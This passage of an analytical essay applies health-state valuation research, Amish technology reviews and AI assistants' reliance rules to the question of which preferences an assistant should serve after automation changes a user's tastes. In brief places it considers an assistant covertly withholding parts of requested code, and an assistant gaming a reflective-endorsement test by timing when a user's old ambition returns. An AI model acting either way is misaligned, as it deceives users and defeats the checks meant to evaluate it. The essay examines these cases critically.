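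The worry about self-interest is weak in practice, because patients score their own conditions highly, which makes cures for those conditions look less worthwhile. Helgesson and colleagues also object that the argument about who pays concerns who should control spending, not how good or bad a condition is to live with. On the latter question, they tentatively favour patients' answers.

The same distinction applies to automation. A driver who would pay for her own lessons doesn't have to give anyone else a say in whether she takes them, so health agencies' practice of asking healthy people gives little support to using the preferences she had before adopting automation. A hospital deciding whether its doctors should practise without AI is more like a health agency, because other people bear the consequences of its decision.

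In *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation* (2002), Menzel, Dolan and colleagues considered whether adaptation makes patients' ratings unsuitable for allocating resources. According to Brazier, they suggested a compromise in which the public would supply the values after learning much more about how patients live and adapt.

Evidence from Loewenstein and Ubel suggests this might change less than one would hope. They asked people to recall good and bad events from their lives and consider whether their feelings about them had faded. Afterwards, people rated the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg more highly. But in a further experiment, the same exercise had no significant effect on how much time people would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability. This need not be a mistake, since a driver could likewise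 accept that she would be perfectly content depending on an app and still not want to become dependent.

### People who have lived both ways

In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) tested whether people who have lived both with and without a condition are neutral judges of the two. They surveyed 567 members of the public and 195 colostomy patients, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed and regained normal bowel function. All three groups valued life with a colostomy using the time trade-off method.

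Former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and about the same as the public, most of whom presumably had never had one. Experience alone therefore doesn't settle the matter. Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients remembered the experience inaccurately and relied instead on a theory of what a colostomy must have done to their lives.

The philosopher Nir Eyal instead suspects that current patients' ratings are the less accurate ones. In *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients* (2020), he proposes multiplying their scores by the ratio of former patients' ratings to theirs. If current patients score a condition at 0.8 and former patients score it at 0.6, current patients' scores for similar conditions would shrink by a quarter, so 0.88 would become 0.66. Eyal would extend the correction to some conditions that have no cure.

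Menzel doubts that the former patients are the better judges. Relief at being cured may make them forget how well they had adapted, and they may want to believe that the treatment they chose was worthwhile. He objects more strongly to correcting the scores for incurable conditions. Nobody recovers from these, so the people who live with the consequences of a funding decision are the adapted patients whose ratings the correction would discount.

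Another possibility is that the two groups of patients had different experiences. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) followed 71 people for six months after a colostomy or a similar operation. Average life satisfaction, on a seven-point scale, rose from 4.06 to 4.52 among those whose operation was permanent and fell from 4.44 to 3.95 among those who could expect a reversal, though the fall was not statistically significant. The researchers think hope of a cure may interfere with adapting. If so, former patients may remember correctly that life with a colostomy was bad for them. The evidence is slight because only 33 people gave usable ratings at both the start and the end.

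These findings complicate the idea of letting the driver try travelling with and without the app and then asking her which she prefers. Whichever way she is travelling when asked, she may underrate her time travelling the other way. A value learner could avoid some errors of memory by asking her during each month, as the researchers did with dialysis patients' moods, but it would still have to choose between her answers if they conflicted. A standing offer of retraining might also keep her from settling happily into using the app, so the offer could change the preference it was meant to measure.

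### Which forms of adaptation should count

Menzel, Dolan and colleagues divide adaptation into eight elements. The table sets each beside an invented counterpart for the driver.

| Element | The patient | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| Skill enhancement | Makes better use of the abilities she still has | Learns to spot the app's mistakes |
| Activity adjustment | Takes up wheelchair aerobics after cycling | Explores on foot and leaves the driving to the app |
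| Goal adjustment | Comes to care about different things | Cares more about talking to her passengers than about the route |
| Altered conception of health | Adopts a new idea of what it is to be healthy | Thinks of navigation as something she and the app do together |
| Heightened stoicism | Ties her happiness to what she thinks she can achieve | Decides not to mind needing directions |
| Lowered expectations | Accepts a diminished life as her fate | Assumes she could never learn the roads again |
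| Cognitive denial | Won't admit how poor her health is | Insists that she still knows the way |
| Failure to recognise full health | Forgets what full health was like | Forgets what it was like to navigate well |

According to Brazier, the first three elements support using patients' own values and the last three count against it. The two in between are harder to classify. Helgesson and colleagues found that heightened stoicism has been used as an argument for both sides.

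Denial and forgetting involve errors that a drive without the app or a month of practice might correct. Lowered expectations are closest to the case of Elster's fox. Goal adjustment matters most for a value learner, because it is a real change in taste but still counts in favour of the person's present values. On this view, a driver who has found something better to do with her attention is entitled to have her new tastes served, even though they conflict with her old ones.

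Applying the list requires evidence about how she changed. If she now values navigation less, the reason could be a new goal or resignation, and her scores are the same in both cases.

Adaptation also raises a question of fairness. In a 2008 paper that Helgesson and colleagues quote, Dolan points out that patients who work hard at adapting could lose out on treatment, because their effort makes the treatment look less valuable. Stolk and van Nooten (2005) raise a related concern in the title of their commentary, *Values for Resource Allocation Should Expose the Adaptation Process, Not the Outcome*. By the same reasoning, a worker who loses a skill at her employer's insistence and makes the best of it should still be eligible for help in recovering it.

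The argument is weaker for the driver. Patients do not choose to be ill, and most of their adaptation is making the best of a loss. The driver chose to use the app because it helped her, and part of the change in her tastes is that she enjoys that help.

### How Amish churches review a device

The driver adopted the app alone and never reviewed the decision. Amish churches review new technology together, and they reject less of it than outsiders often suppose. The sociologist Donald Kraybill describes how the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, do this in *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989).

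Each Amish church district consists of a few dozen households and has its own Ordnung, a largely unwritten set of rules for daily life. Twice a year, before communion, members review the rules and confirm that they agree. When a new device appears, the leaders may wait to see how it affects the families who use it. The church can then accept it, forbid it or limit its use. Many districts, for example, let members ride in cars but not own them. The main concern is whether a device will draw people away from their families, their neighbours and the church.

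Diane Zimmerman Umble documents one such decision in *Holding the Line* (1996), a history of the telephone among the Amish and Old Order Mennonites. In the early 1900s, some Amish families in Lancaster County put telephones in their homes. Others objected that the telephone encouraged gossip and tied the household to the outside world. Around 1910 the church ruled against home telephones. Some members left in a split at about the same time, and the telephone was one of the issues. In later decades, members argued that they needed telephones to call doctors and do business, and the church came to accept shared ones in small sheds away from the house.

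The church had reversed the adoption of the telephone within a few years, while people still remembered life without it and had the habit of visiting. In the models of skill loss, too, a population can go back more easily before its old abilities have faded. The telephone shed was then rather like giving the driver directions only on unfamiliar roads. Members could call a doctor from it, but having to walk there for an ordinary chat made visiting a neighbour relatively more attractive.

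The baseline here is a shared idea of how to live, which the church held before the device arrived and can revise at each review. It differs from what each member wanted before adoption, since some families wanted telephones from the start. It is closest to what Carroll and colleagues call privileged reward, with the church choosing which preferences to privilege.

### Members who would choose otherwise

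An Amish family that had tried the telephone and liked it could not keep it at home and remain in good standing. The family's later preference was informed by experience, but the church's standard prevailed. The Amish can reply that they baptise people who are old enough to decide, usually in their late teens or early twenties, and that members promise to keep the rules. But people make that promise after a childhood under those rules, and baptised members who leave may be shunned by family and friends. By Elster's test of freedom, someone's contentment without a telephone is weaker evidence of what she wants if she could get one only by risking being shunned.

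The US Supreme Court faced a version of this problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), when it allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, objected that the Court had considered the parents' wishes but neglected those of the children, who might want a life outside the community. England's ministers also decided for children who had no settled view when they restricted calculators, but they did so to keep both ways of working open. Ending school at about 14, by contrast, makes the Amish way of life much harder to leave.

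The best defence of a collective rule is that some people's preferences depend on what everyone else does. Once all its neighbours have telephones, a family that prefers visits to calls can't get more visits by giving up its own telephone. The driver had the same problem when her dispatcher set deadlines around the app. Asking each person separately, before or after adoption, will not reveal whether they would have preferred that nobody had the device.

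A personal assistant has no authority to make such a rule. Amish members know the people who decide, take part in the review and can press for a change, as they did over the telephone. An app's users have no such review, so a company that withheld directions for the good of the community would be imposing its own standard. A software team or a hospital department could follow the Amish procedure more closely. It might try an AI tool for three months, have everyone keep doing some of the work by hand, and set the review date before the trial began. It would also have to decide what to do if a colleague wanted to keep the tool after the others had voted to give it up.

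## Rules for assistants that appeal to reflection

An Amish church can decide for its members how much help from a device is good for them, but a software company doesn't have that authority over its users. It could instead try to apply each user's own standard by considering what she would endorse on reflection. Anthropic's rules for its assistant, Claude, include this idea. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT rely more on what the user asks for.

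### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules on reliance

*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Under it, Claude should consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate request, and should not try to foster "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" when this isn't in her genuine interest.

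Askell and Carlsmith define acceptable forms of reliance as "those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. That changes if she has said she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude isn't in her interest. Among Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives, this rule is closest to privileged reward, with the person's considered judgement as the standard. Claude is also supposed to avoid lecturing people or imposing its own idea of what is good for them.

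OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed "root" rules come first, followed by its adjustable system rules, instructions from developers who build products on the model, and instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and the context of a conversation alone can override them. OpenAI prefers to make its rules guidelines where possible, partly to "avoid being paternalistic".

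Emotional dependence is an exception. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October version added a root-level section that discourages "language or behavior that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance". Users cannot switch this rule off. OpenAI revised the document again in December 2025 and August 2026, but its summaries of those changes mainly concern teenagers and factual accuracy and do not cover users losing skills.

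### A request for finished code

Suppose a user tells her assistant in January that she wants to learn to program. She does exercises with it for two months and then starts asking for working scripts. In October she asks for a script to sort her invoices and adds that she doesn't need an explanation.

Under OpenAI's ranking, a user's later instruction replaces an earlier one that conflicts with it, so the assistant writes the script. If the January message belongs to a different conversation, it is at most background. OpenAI wrote this rule to settle conflicting instructions, but here it also makes the user's latest preferences the baseline.

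She could have protected her earlier wish by using a tutoring app. A developer can instruct the assistant never to hand over a complete solution, and that instruction outranks the user's. But she could still leave the app and ask for the script elsewhere.

Anthropic's rule is harder to apply because she fits both halves of its example. She wants a piece of code, and she has said she wants to improve her abilities. Askell and Carlsmith do not say how long such a statement should count after the person stops acting on it. They do rule out one compromise, in which Claude leaves gaps in the script for her to fill and does not tell her why.

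A sensible reply would contain the whole script and one sentence reminding her that she had wanted to learn and offering to let her write the next part. If she declined, Claude would drop the subject. This would take a few seconds of her time if she had changed her mind, whereas refusing to write the script would take up her evening.

Her answer would still describe what she wants in October, with invoices waiting. That may differ from what she would endorse on reflection, and Claude would have to guess how.

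### Approval at the time and later

Data from Anthropic's users provide some evidence of how far immediate approval can mislead. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025 for exchanges that might lead people to believe something false, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They called this disempowerment potential, because a conversation rarely shows what the person did next.

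Severe potential for distortion was rare. It appeared in about 1 conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Even the last rate amounts to about 170 in every million conversations. Mild forms were much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

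The researchers also looked at conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. Approval was below average when there were signs that the person had already acted on a distorted value judgement or against her values, such as by sending a message Claude had written for her and then regretting it. People who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave high ratings.

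These comparisons use different conversations, so they don't show the same person changing her mind. Only some users leave ratings, and the study did not measure whether anyone lost a skill or the wish to use it. But the pattern suggests that training an assistant on immediate ratings could encourage exchanges that some people later regret. Waiting for later ratings would help with those regrets, but not when a false belief still shapes the user's judgement. A user who no longer cares about programming might also see nothing to regret.

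### How the change came about

Another approach is to judge the process that changed a person's preferences, whatever the person thinks of the result. In the essay series *The Value Change Problem* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that some changes in people's values are legitimate and others are not. She tentatively suggests that legitimacy depends on how far people could direct the change themselves, by noticing the influence, evaluating it, and refusing or correcting it along the way.

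The result of this test depends on what happened to the user in March. She may have tried programming, disliked it and decided to spend her evenings on something else. Or she may have asked for one finished script on a busy day, found the next exercise more tedious as a result, and gradually begun asking for scripts without ever deciding to stop learning. Her requests in October would look the same either way, but she directed the first change much more than the second.

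Ammann warns about AI systems that prevent legitimate changes as well as those that cause illegitimate ones. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) addresses a version of the first danger at the scale of a society. Freedman imagines a widely used AI built in 1956 with its values fixed at that date. To keep an AI's values up to date, she proposes periodically collecting preferences from new participants and giving models of those preferences a vote on what the AI does. The method follows changes in values whichever direction they take, so if assistants had made a whole population indifferent to programming, the AI would adopt that indifference too.

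Choices alone may not provide the evidence needed to judge the process. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions, usually a few days apart. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and did so more often when the choice was hard.

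Many participants came to base their decisions on fewer facts about the patients. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people might have worked out what mattered to them or just been tired. An AI should follow the change in the first case and probably ignore it in the second, but the participants' choices are consistent with both explanations. The researchers conclude that systems also need to learn people's reasons. A user's reasons would help with the October request too, although someone who drifted into a habit may not know why she did.

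### Limits on the path

Kanwal and Tran try to turn such concerns into constraints on how a system may change its user. Besides the limit on influence described earlier, they propose four others:

- Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied she may be when she looks back.
- Epistemic integrity forbids the system to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
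- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to preserve more of her options when it is less sure what she wants.

The third could help the user who wants finished code. If she gave up because she thought she was unusually slow, an assistant that had seen her exercises might be able to correct her. The first is less reliable. Her wish for a quick script conflicts with her idea of herself as someone learning to program. She could resolve the conflict by resuming her lessons or by abandoning that idea.

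The second constraint has a similar weakness. Kanwal and Tran write it as

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where τ is everything that happened up to time T, θ_T is the person's preferences at that time, D is her dissatisfaction with what happened, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. Dissatisfaction is high if she would prefer some readily available alternative.

The constraint permits the driver to spend the year with or without the navigation app. In either case, the year she chose scores higher than the alternative by the tastes she has at the end of it (120 to 60 if she used the app, 108 to 96 if she didn't).

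The constraint handles the case of Derek, the reluctant poet, better, because the policy fails if he still hates the life when he looks back. But, as under final reward, the assistant could pass the test by letting his old ambition return just before the evaluation. Kanwal and Tran suggest requiring endorsement over a longer period instead. This would rule out that strategy if the period included Derek's unhappy years, but the driver would be satisfied throughout such a period once her tastes had settled.

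### Standards for a good assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that any set of preferences can be the right target. They accept that informed preferences help decide which preferences to serve when someone changes her mind because she learned something or thought more carefully. But people's values also change through drift, deliberate effort or adaptation to their surroundings. The new preferences then need not be better informed than the old ones, so more information can't show which to serve.

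They propose that a general-purpose assistant should meet standards for good assistants that society would have to agree on. They suggest that such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person values, help her make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best, and let her values develop without manipulating or restricting them. It would also respect other people's interests. They argue that developers already do something like this when training models on people's judgements of whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless. Those judgements are about how well the assistant did its job, and they don't always match what the judges would want for themselves.

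This helps with the October request because people have fairly settled expectations of different roles. A contractor who insisted on teaching a client to write her own software would be doing the job badly, and so would a tutor who did a student's exercises. The user wanted a tutor in January and wants a contractor in October. A good human professional who noticed the switch would probably mention it and then do the work.

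The standard doesn't specify how much weight an assistant should give to values a person no longer expresses, but it prohibits the assistant from deciding this secretly on her behalf. It also allows the assistant to protect third parties. For example, a programmer who maintains hospital software may need to understand her code whether or not she wants to.

### Reflection by someone the tool has changed

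Reflective endorsement may not settle whether to serve the preferences a user had before adopting a tool or those she has afterward, because the tool may already have changed her by the time she reflects.

If the driver reflects before she has the app, she concludes that finding her own way is better, but if she reflects after her tastes have changed, she prefers the app, even when she imagines having her skill back. She need not have made a mistake either time. Reflection can correct false beliefs and faulty reasoning, but it starts from what she cares about, which has changed.

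The objection does not apply if only her skill has faded, because her earlier and later reflections then agree. If she wrongly believes that she could never relearn the roads, accurate information might make her later answer match her earlier one again. Reflection is useful in these cases, which may be common, but it does not give a single baseline when her tastes have changed.

An assistant can also affect how well a person reflects. The user might ask it whether learning to program is still worthwhile, and its answer could shape the very judgement that is supposed to guide the assistant. Reflection takes persistence, and in the fraction experiments, people did worse working alone within minutes of using an assistant. Nobody has shown that this carries over to thinking about one's own life, but it would be a serious problem if it did.

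A company that profits from the user's reliance helped to form her October wish, and if that company can choose when to ask her, it can wait until her answer suits it. This is a problem even if all reflection starts somewhere and her January wish had causes too, perhaps an advertisement for a programming course.

### Asking early

An assistant could ask the user in January, while its influence is still small, what she would like it to do if she later stopped practising programming. She might ask it to say nothing, to remind her once, or to keep offering exercises for a month. This is a better question than whether she wants to learn to program, which would only record a preference that may go out of date.

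Her answer would give the assistant a reason to raise the matter in October without relying on its own view of what is good for her, because she foresaw this change and said how she wanted it handled.

However, someone who answers early has not yet experienced what she is being asked about. Healthy people often misjudge what life with an illness would be like, and someone who has never had a capable assistant may overestimate how much she would mind depending on one. A permanent instruction could also hold her to an ambition she had good reason to drop. It is safer to treat her answer as permission for a reminder, and to let that permission expire after a year unless she renews it.

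### Asking again after a break

The assistant could also suggest that she spend a few weeks programming without it and then ask her again. If she still wanted only finished code after recovering her skill, habit would be a less likely explanation. Elster proposed much the same test for the farm worker who had come to prefer the city.

In the first hour of the break, she would be comparing her own slow progress with the script she could have had at once. The break would need to last until that contrast faded and practice made the work easier. She would also have to agree to it, since an assistant that withdrew its help without asking would be deciding for her.

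A single answer could still be noise. Suppose that on any given day she has a 10% chance of giving an answer that doesn't match her settled view. If the assistant asked on three separate days and took the majority answer, the chance of error would fall to about 3% if the errors were independent, but a stressful month could affect all three answers. Repeated questions might also annoy her or push her towards a view. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that the way people are asked about their preferences helps to form those preferences.

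If a user states the same preference before adopting the automation, while using it and after a break from it, an assistant can serve that preference with some confidence. If her answers differ, we can't tell from the break which one is her true preference, because weeks of practice may have created a new interest instead of reviving the old one.

### Keeping the way back open

An assistant that can't tell which preference to serve can still avoid making a mistake permanent, which is the purpose of Kanwal and Tran's option-preserving constraint. It would let the user have her script in October and make it easy for her to start learning again in December.

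Preserving a skill can make the driver worse off under her new tastes. Suppose she could preserve hers by finding her own way on a tenth of her trips. Under her new tastes, she would score 5 points a month if she found her own way on every trip and 10 if she always used the app. The practice therefore lowers her monthly score from 10 to 9.5, a loss of 6 points over a year. If her old tastes then returned for a year, she would gain 12 points from having kept her skill, because she could score 9 a month on her own and only 8 with the app. If a point is worth the same under both sets of tastes, the practice is worthwhile only if the chance of her old tastes returning is above one-half. It is worth less if she could relearn quickly, and more if her old tastes would last longer than a year.

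An assistant should not press everyone to maintain every skill. People are entitled to give skills up, and someone who has thought about programming and decided to paint instead does not need monthly programming exercises. The case for preserving options is stronger when relearning is slow or the person never really decided to stop.

For the user with the invoices, much of this could be easy. The assistant could write the script in a simple style, keep a record of the exercises she had completed, and occasionally offer her a small part of a job to write herself. It would have to match that part to what she can still do, because resuming in October where she left off in March would be little help if she had forgotten what she learned in the first two months.
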